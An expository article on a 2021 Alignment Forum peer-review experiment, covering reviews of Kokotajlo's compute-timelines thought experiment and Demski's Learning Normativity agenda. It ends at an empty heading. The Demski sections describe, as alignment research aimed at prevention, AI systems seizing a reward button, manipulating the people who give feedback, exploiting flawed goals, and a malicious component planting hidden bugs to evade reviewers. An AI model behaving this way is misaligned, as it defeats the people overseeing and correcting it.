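# The 2021 peer-review experiment on the Alignment Forum by Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret

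## What the three reviewers wanted to find out

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret wrote long public reviews of research posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. The Forum had no formal peer review, and the three wanted a better idea of what it might look like in this field, as they explain in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, the page that collects the series. They published two reviews, one of a post by Daniel Kokotajlo on computing power and the arrival of advanced AI, and one of a research agenda by Abram Demski on how machines could learn norms.

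Shimi was writing essays at the time on how alignment researchers come to know things, and Collman had commented on drafts of them. Shimi continued with the subject at the company Conjecture, for instance in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022). Perret lives in France, has a doctorate in AI focused on language processing, organises AI safety meetups, and reports having mostly lurked on the forums since 2014.

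### Feedback on the Forum in early 2021

The Alignment Forum is an offshoot of LessWrong, a larger discussion site. According to *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of a long series of blog posts on rationality. The LessWrong team opened the Forum in October 2018. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, the Forum's lead developer, Oliver Habryka (2018), wrote that one core goal was to make it easier for newcomers to start on technical alignment research.

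The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share a database, and everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where many more people can join the discussion. Only about 50 to 100 members could post on the Forum directly. Everyone else posted on LessWrong and waited for a member or an administrator to promote their work. In August 2021 the LessWrong team added a submission queue for outsiders. In *Welcome & FAQ!*, the team promised a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation for any rejection. The queue filters for what belongs on the site, and an author learns little from it about whether an argument holds.

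Most public feedback took the form of comments and votes. The team thought of this as a kind of peer review, and in the same FAQ it listed "distributed rating of quality" among the advantages of a forum over a journal or conference. By that summer contributors had written about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or between four and five comments per post. But that average doesn't measure how deeply the comments engaged with the posts, and a vote shows that a reader approved but not what they checked.

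Much of the closer reading happened in private drafts that authors shared with chosen colleagues. The LessWrong user who asked *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* preferred to comment in public and did not want good comments to go to waste. One answer was that people who represent an organisation or hold sensitive information cannot talk freely in public. The software also matters, because a reader of a shared document can mark one sentence as confusing and move on. As part of an experiment discussed with Shimi, another user tried commenting in that offhand way on one of Shimi's posts and found it surprisingly hard. Each small remark became a bigger deal than the user intended, and the whole came out more critical than felt right in public.

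The alignment researcher Seb Farquhar has pointed out another weakness of circulating drafts. Criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable and takes effort to absorb, so authors probably seek out less of it than they should.

In journal peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to other specialists, usually before publication, and they report back. Their reports are usually advisory, as Times Higher Education's *Peer review* guide for referees explains, and the editor decides. The reports have traditionally stayed confidential, though Science Editor (2023) suggests that this may be changing. The author of a journal article therefore gets criticism from people who have agreed to read the whole article. An author on the Forum in early 2021 could get private criticism from friends and public criticism from anyone interested, but nobody was responsible for reading the whole post.

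### The call for suggestions

Shimi (2021) announced the project on 16 February 2021 in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, where he asked readers for posts to review. He began by asking how to write a good and useful review of a technical post on the Forum, and answered, "I don't know." Like many people, he tended to comment on posts close to his own research, or to use comments to write down ideas the posts had given him. Because such comments follow the commenter's interests, a post unrelated to anyone's current project may get none, even if it badly needs checking.

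He expected more from the good reviews that researchers in established fields get "if you're lucky". In his experience, such reviews could help the author by dramatically improving the research and lending it some prestige. They could also help people find their way around the field, including readers who may never speak to the author. One of the three reviewers added in the discussion that helping people navigate the field was a large part of their personal motivation.

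Shimi, Collman and Perret planned to review various posts, ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful, and use the answers to work out how to review alignment research. If that went well, they hoped to write guidelines for an official Forum review process, though no such guidelines are known to have appeared. Some members of the LessWrong team supported the idea, but Shimi stressed that the project was unofficial, describing it as "just the three of us trying out something."

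The reviewers already had posts in mind, but they asked for suggestions because their own list leaned towards subjects they were comfortable with. Almost anything on the Forum was eligible, including work on specific risks, forecasts, and clarifying confused concepts. They ruled out only what was clearly not a research output, such as podcast transcripts.

In the introduction to the first review, *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, the three listed what they wanted to learn:

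1. How much useful feedback comes simply from treating review as a job?
2. Can any alignment researcher usefully review any other's work?
3. Which kinds of review help the field?

The answers would presumably matter to anyone designing an official review process. If most of a review's value comes from someone reading the post carefully, whether or not it relates to their own work, then the Forum mainly lacks people assigned to do this, and assigning some would help. How many people could do it depends on whether researchers can review work outside their specialities. Alignment research in 2021 consisted of several schools, each tied to a particular researcher or laboratory, and if only insiders can judge a school's work, its reviewers will mostly be friends and collaborators. Journals and conferences offered no easy solution, since one of the faults Farquhar lists is that they have few expert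 reviewers in alignment.

Three people reviewed a few posts, with no comparison against ordinary comments, so the experiment could give them impressions but not firm answers to these questions. That seems reasonable for a trial run, and Shimi never presented it as more than that.

### What people asked for

Five people posted seven answers to the call. All five asked for feedback on their own work, sometimes alongside other people's. Charlie Steiner had a post on communication and preferences that had never received any feedback. Gordon Seidoh Worley had summarised a published paper and could not tell whether the lack of engagement meant that readers disagreed or found the point too obvious. Jsevillamol had co-written a post explaining why quantum computing would not help with alignment, and readers then asked why it would help. These answers are decent evidence that some authors wanted more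 than they got from the comment section, but weak evidence about authors in general, because the call listed wanting feedback on one's own post as a good reason to reply.

John Wentworth made the most developed suggestion, a kind of review that authors could request by saying "come at me bro". He argued that much of the writing on the two sites is exploratory, and that the community has to tolerate half-finished ideas if people are to share them. But sometimes an author is confident in a result and wants others to try hard to refute it, partly so that everyone can see it survive. Wentworth did not want this to be the default, but he wanted readers to treat posts that survived as more solid, and he offered five of his own for review. Beyond errors in the proofs, he would accept as valid objections that a framing was wrong, or that a claim was true but useless. Shimi replied that he had in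 mind a similar process, which authors could request for more polished research and which would end with a tag showing that the post had been peer reviewed.

Kokotajlo proposed that the reviewers sort all Forum posts by karma, the score that readers' votes produce, and take the ones at the top. Karma presumably tracks how much people like a post, so an error in a high-scoring post could mislead more readers. This is a good way to catch influential mistakes, but it wouldn't help Steiner and Worley, who complained that nobody had engaged with their posts.

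Kokotajlo also offered two posts of his own. He first suggested a rebuttal of a widely cited technical argument, because the call mentioned technical posts. He then added his post on computing power, which had received less feedback than he expected. When Shimi asked him to pick one, he chose the post on computing power because more decisions depended on it, although he called it "more of a fuzzy thing, not crunchy logic" and had thought it less suitable for review. It became the subject of the first review.

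One of Worley's suggestions was a research agenda, which sets out and motivates a group of open problems without claiming to solve them. Shimi wanted to cover the field's various agendas but doubted that reviewing them made sense, since it seemed to him that only the underlying research could be reviewed. Collman saw no good reason to exclude agendas, provided that reviewers treated them differently from posts with a specific technical result. He thought the purpose of reviewing was to improve how the field as a whole conducts its search, and that feedback on a high-level plan might be an efficient way to do that. If an agenda's direction rests on particular assumptions and arguments, reviewers can examine these before years of work depend on them.

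Collman worried that review might put too much pressure on researchers to choose paths that are clear and simply justified. A promising direction can be hard to defend at the start, and a field that rewards defensible plans may lose it. He had no remedy beyond keeping the danger in mind, but his side of the argument evidently prevailed, since the second review covered Demski's agenda.

### Public review and the author's consent

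After the first two reviews came out, a commenter on the call asked whether the reviewers sought authors' permission and gave them an easy way to decline. The commenter wrote that academic review is usually private for good reasons, and that some authors would find public review so uncomfortable that they might stop posting.

Shimi disagreed that peer review should be private. He thought anyone who publishes on a publicly readable forum, where other researchers are expected to respond, would value a thoughtful review. But he conceded that the reviewers should at least notify authors before publishing a review. He said they had "sort of" done so for the first two reviews by asking people what they wanted reviewed, and that they should make it a habit.

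The commenter thanked him and argued for asking authors' permission rather than just notifying them. Even highly accomplished authors, the commenter said, already held back from posting because they feared for their reputations. An author's friends will read a review on a forum, but they seldom read reviews on OpenReview, a site that hosts reviews of conference papers. Forums also let people share unpolished thoughts, and a prominent negative review of an off-the-cuff post could stop that.

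The commenter seems to have the stronger argument. Kokotajlo had volunteered his post and wrote under the review that he was honoured, so his case shows only that a willing author may welcome the attention. None of the seven replies to the call came from Demski or proposed his agenda, so if the reviewers asked him, they did so elsewhere. The two positions are also closer than they look, because Wentworth's version of review, which authors request when they feel ready, would almost completely meet the objection, and Shimi had already endorsed it.

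Scientists who review preprints, papers posted before a journal has accepted them, face much the same tension. Like Shimi, ASAPbio's *Resources for Reviewers* starts from the premise that an author who posts a preprint has made it public and anyone may respond. But it advises reviewers who are unsure whether to include a harsh judgement to err on the side of caution.

### The format and the map of the field

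Both reviews follow the same method, in which one of the three writes the text and the other two approve it. Jérémy Perret wrote the second review, and warned readers that his perspective would probably bias the content despite the others' approval. Each review first summarizes the post. The reviewers then identify the hypotheses the post depends on and ask whether its examples and arguments support them. Finally, they discuss the post's relevance to the field. They don't decide whether to accept or reject the post, since that would have little point when it is already online.

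The reviewers judged relevance using a division of alignment research that Shimi had proposed in an essay shortly after the call. He started from the complaint that readers of an alignment post mostly have to guess its relevance from the author's name and a few keywords. He compared this with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to compute, where readers can recognise a paper's type of result and know how that type bears on the field's large questions.

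Shimi compressed the alignment problem into the phrase "Make AIs well-behaved" and split research according to its parts:

- Which AI will be built? This covers forecasts of when advanced systems will arrive, and studies of how the likely kinds of system work.
- What does good behaviour mean? Here researchers try to state what people want from such systems, and explore what follows from a given statement.
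- How can people obtain it? This covers proposed solutions, criticisms of them, and proofs that some approach cannot work.

Any proposed solution assumes some answer to the other two questions, often implicitly, and Shimi thought that authors who stated their answers would be much easier to understand. He also argued against rushing to find a single paradigm, in Thomas Kuhn's sense of shared assumptions about theories, worthwhile problems and what counts as solving them. He thought too little was settled for everyone to commit to one picture of future AI or one definition of good behaviour. He acknowledged that some posts fit more than one category and that some valuable work, such as Wentworth's on abstraction, fits none.

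The reviews were meant to test this scheme too. A commenter on the essay liked the plan but noted that the outcome would depend on Shimi's own judgement of the scheme's usefulness. Shimi answered that he had recruited Collman and Perret partly because they were less invested in the scheme and could be quite critical, and that the group had deliberately chosen some posts that did not fit it neatly. The two reviews that appeared were an easier test than that. Shimi's essay had already used Kokotajlo's posts as an example of research on which AI will be built, and Perret found that Demski's agenda fell "squarely" under the meaning of good behaviour.

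## The first review: a post on computing power and AI timelines

Daniel Kokotajlo published "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" on 1 March 2021, about two weeks after Shimi's call for suggestions. He asked readers to imagine that AI developers keep the ideas and methods of 2020 but magically receive 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more computing power, or a trillion times as much. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations), so developers in the imagined world could use about 10³⁵ FLOP on one system.

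His first question was what they could build. He sketched five answers:

- **OmegaStar:** a version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, enlarged to the size of a human brain and trained on thousands of games and much of the internet.
- **Amp(GPT-7):** a vastly larger successor to GPT-3, with many copies organised to work together on problems too hard for one.
- **Crystal Nights:** a simulated world in which artificial creatures evolve intelligence, named after a short story by Greg Egan.
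- **Skunkworks:** an engineering project that uses detailed physical simulation and automated search to design new technology.
- **Neuromorph:** a rough scan of a real brain, with a computer search to fill in whatever the scan missed.

His second question was how likely it was that transformative AI (TAI) would soon follow in this world. TAI means AI with an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Kokotajlo later put his own estimate at 80 to 90%.

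### Why twelve orders of magnitude

The number comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, the biological anchors report. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train TAI and when somebody would be able to afford it. Nobody knew the first quantity, so she took several guesses from biology and weighted them by plausibility. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, for which her median was about 10²⁸ FLOP. The highest was the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution, at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Her estimates for training a neural network comparable to a brain ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long the network had to work on a task before learning whether it had done well. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and the largest neural network anchor 15%.

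The anchors give a probability distribution over how much more computing power TAI would need, given what researchers knew in 2020. The median was about +12 OOMs. Two trends then turn the distribution into dates. Developers gain computing power as they buy more and better chips, and better algorithms reduce the amount TAI would need. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve that amount every two to three and a half years, and arrived at a median date for TAI in the 2050s.

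Kokotajlo had spent a few months with the report and its spreadsheet, replacing Cotra's settings with values he found more plausible. The largest difference between their forecasts came from the distribution over training requirements. He wrote the post to draw attention to that disagreement and to let people argue about it without first mastering the report. In Cotra's model, the answer to his second question is 50%. Kokotajlo calculated that changing this to 80%, while otherwise keeping the shape of her distribution, moves the median date to the late 2030s.

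### What the reviewers found

Shimi wrote the review. He, Collman and Perret found the five scenarios worrying and thought the argument succeeded on its own terms. In their conclusion to *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, they called the post a well-written argument for short timelines, meaning TAI arriving soon. They also credited Kokotajlo with turning a vague disagreement about timelines into a question people could answer.

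They complained that Kokotajlo's presentation left too much to his references, especially in the AlphaStar and GPT-7 examples, where readers had to follow the links to find steps the argument needed. This seems a fair point about a post meant to spare people from reading a long report.

Their main criticism was that the post depended on a premise Kokotajlo never defended. They wrote that its relevance seemed to rest mostly on the hypothesis that developers could plausibly soon obtain 12 orders of magnitude more computing power, and everything that goes with it. If they couldn't, the reviewers saw no reason for the scenarios to shorten anyone's timelines. A trillion times more arithmetic would also be of limited use without matching growth in memory and in the bandwidth for moving data between parts of a machine, because processors would sit idle much of the time, waiting for data.

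The reviewers said they had not studied Cotra's report in full. They partly blamed the post for this, because Kokotajlo had not pointed to any source from which a reader could extract the premise "without a tremendous investment of work". This left them unsure how the post mattered to the field, though they thought more argument for the premise would help convince them that the work was crucial.

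The reviewers also disagreed about where the post belonged in Shimi's three-part division of alignment research. Shimi thought it fitted perfectly under the question of which AI people will build. Collman and Perret were less sure that an argument about when TAI will arrive belongs there, and read the post more as a warning to people who expect TAI to need better algorithms. The reviewers left the question open and asked readers for their views.

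### The premise that was not there

Kokotajlo thanked the reviewers but said the post did not assume the premise they had attributed to it. He did not believe that premise himself, and expected nobody to get anywhere near 12 orders of magnitude more computing power soon.

His argument used Cotra's distribution. If developers can increase compute by about six OOMs in the near future, the chance of TAI in that period depends on how much probability lies between 0 and +6. The more confident someone is that +12 OOMs would be enough, the more probability they have to spread below +12, and some of it will normally fall between 0 and +6. The trillionfold increase is a thought experiment for estimating how much probability belongs below +12, so it doesn't matter whether anyone ever builds such a computer. The objection about memory and bandwidth is much weaker for the same reason.

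Shimi reread the post and found that he had misread a preposition. Kokotajlo had written that the distribution should have the bulk of its mass "by the 10^35 mark", and Shimi had read "by" as "at". He therefore thought Kokotajlo was claiming that TAI would need about a trillion times more computing power, which made it matter a lot whether anyone could get that much. Readers who knew Cotra's report would probably have caught the mistake, since her distribution also covers smaller amounts.

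But Shimi thought the objection still applied in another form. Although Kokotajlo no longer had to show that +12 OOMs were coming soon, he did have to show why examples set at +12 should change anyone's mind about +6. Kokotajlo agreed that the post didn't argue for any particular way to distribute probability within the twelve OOMs. He had only described what follows if a reader distributes it as Cotra did.

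### Does confidence about +12 say anything about +6?

Shimi expressed his doubt through an analogy with money. He asked why an explanation of how to make a product with 10¹² dollars would change anyone's estimate of whether 10⁶ dollars is enough. If the method works with the smaller sum, he argued, the person should have described it with that sum, and if it doesn't, they have given no evidence about whether the smaller sum is enough.

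Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. You overhear that a town is building a bridge and, with no idea how much steel it needs, you spread your guesses from 10² to 10⁹ tons. Then you learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. The town's bridge will almost certainly need no more than that, so you discard the larger figures. You spread the probability you had placed on them over all the remaining figures, rather than piling it just under the new limit, so you become more confident even in 10² and 10³ tons. This is called renormalising, which means ruling out some hypotheses and scaling up the rest in proportion so that the probabilities again sum to one.

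Shimi accepted that an update of this kind works as Kokotajlo described, but suspected that it applied to only part of the problem. He pictured several routes to TAI, each with its own distribution over dates. One is "prosaic AGI", general AI built by scaling up existing techniques. The post might convince a sceptic that this route needs less computing power than they had thought, but not necessarily that it will lead to TAI first.

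Kokotajlo also conceded that his choice of 12 OOMs over 6 was a little suspicious, since an author with a good case for 6 would presumably have made it. He added that his calculations for Crystal Nights probably counted against a version with only +6. He said he had good reasons for choosing 12, and that the scenarios were mostly evidence that TAI would not take more than 12. He allowed that Shimi might be right that the post should have focused on the nearer range.

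His second argument didn't depend on renormalising. Suppose a reader puts 80% on +12 OOMs being enough but only 20% on +6. The 60-point difference must then lie between +7 and +12. Kokotajlo drew the least steep such distribution he could, with 1% on needing one more OOM, 2% on two, 3% on three and so on. The curve has to climb to a peak just before +12 and then drop sharply. Given how little anyone knew about AI, he thought it overconfident to treat +11 as so much more likely than +13. Even this distribution gave about a 20% chance of TAI by 2030, depending on how fast developers scaled up and algorithms improved.

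Shimi defended the drop. He reasoned that if a trillion times more computing power were not enough, something fundamental must be wrong with the approach, and another factor of ten would be unlikely to fix it. He added that this way of thinking felt weird to him and might be completely wrong. His reasoning explains why someone might put little probability on +13. But failure at +10 or +11 would also be a sign of some deeper obstacle, so the reasoning doesn't justify putting the peak just before +12, which stands out mainly because Kokotajlo set his scenarios there.

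### Collman's coins

Collman objected to the renormalising itself, using an example with two fair coins. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If the first lands tails, you score 2 if the second lands heads and 3 if it lands tails. At the start, the chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 25% and 25%.

Now you look only at the second coin and see heads, which rules out a score of 3. The second coin carries no information about the first, which still has an even chance of having landed heads, so scores of 1 and 2 now have a probability of 50% each. The entire 25% from the score of 3 goes to the score of 2. Scaling up the other two probabilities in proportion would wrongly give 66.7% for a score of 1 and 33.3% for a score of 2.

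Kokotajlo pointed out that ordinary Bayesian updating handles this case if one divides the hypotheses finely enough. A score of 1 can happen in two ways, with the second coin heads or tails, and seeing heads eliminates one of them. That leaves 25% for a score of 1 and 25% for a score of 2, which scale up to 50% each. Collman agreed that everyone renormalises in the end. The mistake is to do it before asking how the evidence affects each remaining hypothesis.

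He thought the AI case could work in the same way. He gave some probability to fewer than four more OOMs being enough, largely because some unforeseen combination of effects might make AI improve surprisingly fast. Kokotajlo's scenarios describe what developers could do straightforwardly with a huge budget, so Collman thought they provided little evidence about such surprises. Learning that the straightforward approach works at +12 OOMs should therefore barely change the chance of a surprise at +3.

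### A worked example

The size of the disagreement is easier to see with numbers. The figures here are illustrative and come from neither Kokotajlo nor Collman. A reader starts with 15% on TAI needing 0 to 6 more OOMs, 35% on 7 to 12, and 50% on more than 12, which includes the possibility that no amount would do. The scenarios then persuade the reader to cut the last figure to 20%. That frees 30 percentage points, which can go to different places:

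| | 0 to 6 OOMs | 7 to 12 OOMs | More than 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the post | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| After renormalising | 24% | 56% | 20% |
| After leaving the lowest group untouched | 15% | 65% | 20% |

Bayes' rule shows what would decide between the last two rows. Let *e* stand for the fact that the scenarios make a persuasive case for +12 OOMs being enough, and call the first two groups "low" and "middle". Then:

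P(low | *e*) / P(middle | *e*) = [P(low) / P(middle)] × [P(*e* | low) / P(*e* | middle)]

The first ratio on the right is 15/35, or about 0.43. Renormalising gives 24/56, which is the same, so the second ratio must be 1. The reader must therefore think a persuasive case equally likely whether TAI needs a small increase in computing power or a medium one. Leaving the lowest group at 15% gives 15/65, or about 0.23, so the second ratio must be about 0.54. The reader must then think a persuasive case about half as likely if TAI needs a small increase as if it needs a medium one.

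At first sight the second assumption looks odd. If +6 OOMs are enough, then so are +12, and the case for +12 should be easier to make. Kokotajlo argued along similar lines that his scenarios would be almost as convincing at +11 as at +12, and only a little less so at +10, so a reader who accepts them should also lower the probability that TAI needs the full twelve. This takes probability away from the top of the middle group, and the lowest group should gain more than its proportional share. If the second ratio were 1.5, for instance, the example would end at about 31%, 49% and 20%.

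Collman's assumption makes more sense if TAI after a small increase would require the kind of surprise he described. The scenarios could then fail to persuade even if +6 OOMs were enough, because they would never mention what made it enough. This is most plausible at the bottom of the range. Collman expected the case for TAI at +1 to be almost independent of the post, and the case at +8 to be affected by it. Most of the probability in the lowest group could easily sit near +5 and +6, as it does in Kokotajlo's drawing, and Kokotajlo's argument applies better there. For the group as a whole, the answer therefore seems closer to renormalising than to no change, at least for a reader who doesn't rely on surprises to expect TAI from a small increase.

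By the end the two had moved closer. Collman agreed entirely that anyone who finds the scenarios nearly as convincing at +9 or +10 should lower their probabilities for those figures too. He said he was really confident only that nobody can discard the high figures and renormalise without further assumptions. He thought the right adjustment for the lower range was somewhere between renormalising and none at all, but was not at all sure where. His own probability for the lowest figures had risen only very slightly. Kokotajlo conceded that readers are not completely ignorant of how the evidence affects each hypothesis, but still thought most of them should update roughly as he had described, or move further towards the low figures. He said they were arguing somewhat in circles, though making progress, and suggested a call.

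The difference matters because modest changes in these percentages move the forecast by years. Joe Carlsmith, another researcher, put 65% on +12 being enough and 25% on +6. In a later exchange, Kokotajlo guessed that this placed Carlsmith's median at about +10, entered that in an online forecasting model, and got a 50% chance of a singularity (a runaway acceleration of technological change) by 2033.

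### The forecast since 2021

The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 3.6 times a year, according to the Epoch AI figures in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026. Over six years, that is a little over three OOMs. Better algorithms also made each unit of computing power about three times as effective every year over the same period, whereas Cotra had expected an annual gain of about 30%. Together the two trends amount to roughly one OOM a year, so if the pace has held, developers have now crossed about six of the twelve OOMs in Kokotajlo's thought experiment. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into an extended version of Cotra's model, its estimate for general AI moved to 2030. Kokotajlo now forecasts a narrower milestone, the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software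 engineers. His median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where Kokotajlo and two colleagues wrote that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Cotra had already brought her median for TAI forward to 2040 by 2022. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering from that January already felt much too conservative.

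## The second review: a research agenda on learning norms

Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda on how a machine could learn correct behaviour when nobody can give it fully reliable instruction, in November 2020. Demski uses "normativity" to refer to correct behaviour, or roughly what people mean by "should".

Demski's main example is language. Native speakers recognise most mistakes, but they can't state all the rules of grammar, and linguists are still looking for them. Copying what people write isn't enough, because people make typos, and a child has to learn which examples to ignore. Even competent speakers sometimes misjudge a sentence. Behaviour, rules and judgements all provide a lot of information about correct usage, but none of them defines it. Yet nearly everyone learns to speak, and he wanted a theory of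 how machines could learn human values under similar conditions.

### What Demski asked for

Demski's first requirement is that a system should be able to learn even though any piece of feedback might be wrong. It helps if people can express doubt. Someone labelling a photograph could give a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 for "cat" over "dog" instead of a definite label. A system that had thought the two equally likely would then give "cat" a 90% probability, while one that had thought "dog" nine times as likely would now consider them equally likely. He also wanted systems to reinterpret feedback. A system might learn that a teacher's judgements are worse just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad".

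This leads to an infinite regress. Suppose a teacher marks a sentence in an AI's letter as wrong, and a colleague tells the AI to ignore any marks the teacher makes before lunch. The colleague's advice is feedback about feedback, and it could be wrong too. The AI needs some way to judge that advice, and whoever supplies it can also make mistakes. Developers can end the regress by declaring one level correct, but the AI will then never correct a mistake they made at that level.

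Specifying values leads to the same problem. If developers write down a goal, they will probably get it slightly wrong. A system that pursues a flawed measure hard enough tends to exploit the flaws, as Goodhart's law predicts. Developers could have the system learn the goal from people, but then they must specify how it learns, and a bad method could encourage it to manipulate those people. They could have it learn how to learn, and so on. Demski thought each step gained something but left a new specification problem.

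His second requirement is therefore that the system learn at every level, without a perfect loss function (the formula that scores its errors in training) at any of them. Nobody can teach infinitely many levels separately, so what the system learns at one level must carry over to others. For example, Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, is a good rule of thumb at almost every level.

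The third is feedback on how a system reaches its answers. For a system that learns to predict its rewards, the most accurate theory may be that rewards come from a physical button, which gives the system a reason to seize the button. Rewarding good answers won't discredit this theory, because the theory predicts those rewards too. But a person who could inspect the system's reasoning could mark the theory itself as bad. When a commenter asked whether this was an established result, Demski said he had looked for a citation and not found one.

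Demski also wanted systems to generalise from such corrections, which ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't do by itself. Suppose a system gives 30% each to two theories with the same dangerous flaw and 40% to a sound one. If a person rules out one flawed theory and the system renormalises, the other rises to 43%, even though the same objection applies to it. A second system could learn to spot bad theories, but nobody would be correcting that system. He wanted every part that adapts to be open to correction, including the part that handles corrections.

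### Recursive quantilizers

Demski worried that these requirements would look impossible, so he sketched a system that might meet them. He based it on quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of possible actions instead of always taking the top one. A quantilizer needs a way to score actions, a "safe distribution" of actions that are rarely catastrophic, and a fraction to keep. The safe distribution might come from imitating people.

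If a share *c* of the supposedly safe actions is catastrophic and the quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring share *q*, the risk of catastrophe is at most *c*/*q*. For example, if one action in 10,000 is catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top tenth, the risk is at most 1 in 1,000, even if all the catastrophic actions score well.

Developers could get any of the three inputs wrong. In the recursive version, other quantilizers choose these inputs, further quantilizers choose the inputs to those quantilizers, and so on. To make this manageable, Demski combined a proposed answer, a scoring method, a safe distribution and a fraction into one package called a UTAA ("unified type for all arguments"). Each quantilizer takes one input from each of three UTAAs and produces a new UTAA. The process repeats until another round would leave the mix of UTAAs unchanged. The user then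 draws one UTAA from the mix and reads its answer.

Every level has the same form, so people can criticise an answer, a method for scoring answers, or a method for scoring those methods. The system treats each criticism as evidence about which mix of UTAAs it should have started from.

Demski judged that this met several of his requirements but fell short on two. The rule for turning feedback into evidence stays fixed, so a system that learns to understand people better can't reinterpret what they told it earlier. The starting mix also can't be fully corrected. A malicious UTAA could choose innocent-looking successors with hidden bugs and be gone by the later rounds, when people would be looking for it.

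He proposed a new version in *Recursive Quantilizers II* in December 2020. The first round follows people's feedback literally, and the systems chosen in that round interpret the feedback more intelligently in later rounds. But by then he was beginning to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. Each round adds risk. Even if the risk is limited to 1 in 1,000 per round, the total over a hundred rounds can still reach about 1 in 10. A bad scoring method picked by chance could also spoil every round after it.

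### What the reviewers objected to

The review appeared on 6 June 2021. The three reviewers called the agenda thought-provoking and hoped it would lead to interesting results. They agreed that it differed from existing proposals. A system that learns from human approval, for instance, uses only one level of feedback, whereas Demski also wanted feedback about the approval.

Their main objection was to the language example. Perret argued that language has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and what readers accept varies by genre and reader. A system that wrote better than people would beat them at many tasks with different norms rather than come closer to one ideal.

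Demski had claimed less than this suggests. He wrote that there is a right and a wrong way to use language "to some degree", and described norms as the result of a complex negotiation between people. His list of ways a machine could outdo human writers also allowed for context, since he wanted factual accuracy "when truth was called for, rather than fiction". The example also works if different kinds of writing have different norms, since a journalist and a novelist can each make mistakes by the standards of their own work, and neither can fully write those standards down.

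The objection is stronger where people disagree about the same case. If one teacher marks a split infinitive as wrong and another accepts it, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may follow different norms. Demski's agenda contains no test to distinguish the two, so the reviewers were right to ask for more clarity.

A commenter on the agenda had wondered whether rules fail mainly because languages change. Demski answered that nobody could fully state the rules even if English stopped changing today. He added that people who thought carefully about how language should work would probably want it to adapt.

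The reviewers also complained that Demski didn't define "feedback" or "process", and thought the field needed a clearer idea of learning before anyone added layers of feedback. This is partly fair, but Demski does explain that, for a Bayesian system, feedback on the process means direct feedback on hypotheses. One of the problems he wanted the agenda to solve was what it would mean to learn from such feedback.

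They would have moved the quantilizers to a separate post, because that part was much more technical and suited a different audience. This would probably have pleased at least one early commenter, who agreed with everything up to the quantilizers but didn't understand them well enough to have an opinion. But Perret didn't mention that Demski had revised the model six months earlier and come to doubt its foundation. That would have mattered more to anyone thinking of building on the model.

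### Whether safety depends on it

Finally, the reviewers criticized the post for not showing that its requirements are critical for safety, so a reader could dismiss them as "nice to have". They acknowledged that Demski had since made that case in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021). There he wrote that he had been fairly satisfied with his requirements but not with his explanation of why they mattered.

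One of his arguments is that people will make mistakes in their feedback, the loss function and the design of the system. The requirements are meant to keep all of these mistakes correctable. Another is that developers need to steer a system away from hypotheses that contain optimisers with their own goals, but have no rigorous theory of how to do it.

Demski had faced a tougher challenge months before the review, in the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*. A reader preparing a summary for the Alignment Newsletter doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels and thought that a good-enough way of interpreting feedback might be enough. Demski replied that the system only had to be able to accept feedback at every level, and that it could apply lessons from lower levels to higher ones. He expected any fixed interpretation to break down in a sufficiently powerful system.

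The reader agreed about arbitrarily powerful systems, but expected a fixed interpretation to keep working until AI was well beyond human ability, by which time it could help design its successors. The reader also thought developers could notice when a method stopped working and repair it. Demski answered that even a system slightly smarter than any human, with slightly wrong values, could do subtle and lasting damage. Much therefore depends on whether developers would notice a failure in time. If they would, learning at every level looks more like an ambitious ideal than a necessity.

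### Three ways to stop the regress

Perret found three suggestions in the agenda for dealing with the regress, and objected to each:

- **Learn what people really mean by their feedback.** This seemed to restate the problem, since the system can't fully trust any of the feedback it would learn from.
- **Combine all the levels in one learner.** Occam's razor may help at every level, but what would provide feedback on how the learner applies it? The plan also assumes that the levels contain a finite amount of useful information, and that higher ones don't provide increasingly relevant feedback.
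- **Build one level that accepts feedback about itself.** This stops the regress, but the result depends heavily on the system's initial assumptions, and different systems might examine themselves and reach different conclusions about norms.

The reviewers didn't hold these problems against Demski, because an agenda doesn't have to solve the problems it raises. He had also raised much of this himself, writing that learning what people mean seems to rule out a fixed loss function, that Occam's razor needs supplementary information, and that a system judging itself must start out benign.

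The worry that higher levels might be ever more relevant went further. Demski had partly addressed it in November 2020, when Shimi asked under *Normativity* whether Demski meant to stop at some level after all. Demski said that people could stop teaching once the machine's uncertainty roughly matched their own, because its general lessons would carry over to levels nobody had taught. This answer helps only if the higher levels are similar enough to the lower ones.

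Demski does not appear to have replied to the review. He has continued the work in the series *Pointing at Normativity*, which now has ten posts. The four he has added since 2023 include *Complete Feedback* and *Teleosemantics!*, named for the theory that a representation gets its meaning from its purpose.

### An argument and an agenda

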